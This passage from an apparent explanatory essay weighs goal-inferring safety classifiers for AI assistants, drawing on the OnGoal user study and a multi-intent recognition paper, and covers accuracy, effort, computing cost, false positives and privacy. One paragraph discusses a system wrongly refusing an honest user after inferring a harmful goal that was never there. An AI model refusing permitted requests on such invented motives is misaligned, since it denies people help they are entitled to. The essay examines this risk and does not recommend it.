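People who used OnGoal rated the effort of reviewing their progress at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 in the other group, and also reported lower mental demand. They tried more ways of getting the model to do what they wanted. But by the system's own evaluation, the chatbot's answers satisfied about the same number of goals in both groups (3.7 and 3.8 of six).

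The study provides very little evidence about whether a system can infer goals correctly. The researchers entered the six goals in advance, locked them, and disabled the controls for editing the list. They also didn't compare the system's output with expert labels. Participants rated its accuracy at 4.1 out of 5 for inferring goals, 4.0 for merging them and 2.9 for evaluating the answers.

Seeing the system's judgment can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. One participant changed an evaluation from "no" to "yes" after reading the system's explanation, and another described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". The first participant may have noticed something they had missed. Still, a user's agreement with an inferred goal is weaker evidence if the system suggested the goal first.

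A visible list helps a safety classifier most with goals that users are happy to acknowledge. The landlord could usefully delete "give a reference" after changing his mind. But if the list included "make trouble for the tenant at work", he would delete that too, whether or not it was one of his aims.

### What a longer account costs

Of the drawbacks of inferring several aims, computing time is the easiest to measure. In *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (2025), Ahmad, Kowol and colleagues used three open language models from 2023 to label the intents in 7,374 user messages from MultiWOZ. Each model took about 300 minutes on two graphics processors, or 2.4 seconds per message. The fine-tuned AIMS classifier took less than 5 milliseconds per prompt, although the hardware and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. OnGoal runs three extra steps for every message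 and makes more evaluations as its list of goals grows. An operator could save much of this computing time by inferring a full list only when a fast classifier is uncertain.

Invented goals are probably a more serious problem. The best of the three models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B, found 84% of the messages in which a user asked for information about a restaurant, but only 15% of the messages it labeled as such requests were correct. There were 243 real requests, so it must have labeled about 200 messages correctly and more than 1,100 incorrectly. A small classifier trained on the task did far better when it was also given the previous message, finding 89% of the requests with 82% of its labels correct. Without that message, the figures were 56% and 61%.

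Wrongly inferring that a user wants a restaurant does little damage, but wrongly inferring that they want to harass someone could lead a system to refuse an honest user. The risk grows with the number of harmful goals the system checks for. If it checks for 20 and wrongly reports each in 1% of harmless conversations, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one in 18% of them. A designer could require the system to quote the user for every harmful goal it reports, much as OnGoal links each inferred goal to a phrase. This would remove many false inferences, but also any correct inference about a motive the user never expressed.

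The third drawback is the risk to privacy, which none of these studies measures. The landlord did ask for an employer's name, but "wants to embarrass a former tenant" is a model's accusation and may be false. If an operator stores it with his account, it could affect how a system treats his later, unrelated requests, and anyone who obtained the record might take it as fact. The record also includes the debt of the tenant, who never used the assistant. Ahmad and colleagues point out that small open models let organizations process confidential data on their own machines. That limits who receives the data, but the organization still has a record of guesses about people's motives.

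An operator can reduce this problem by deleting inferred motives when the conversation ends and keeping only the requests and the verdict. But a classifier would then miss a harmful aim that someone pursues over several conversations. Within a single conversation, the operator could use an uncertain motive as a reason to ask a question or send one request for review, without recording it as one of the user's goals.
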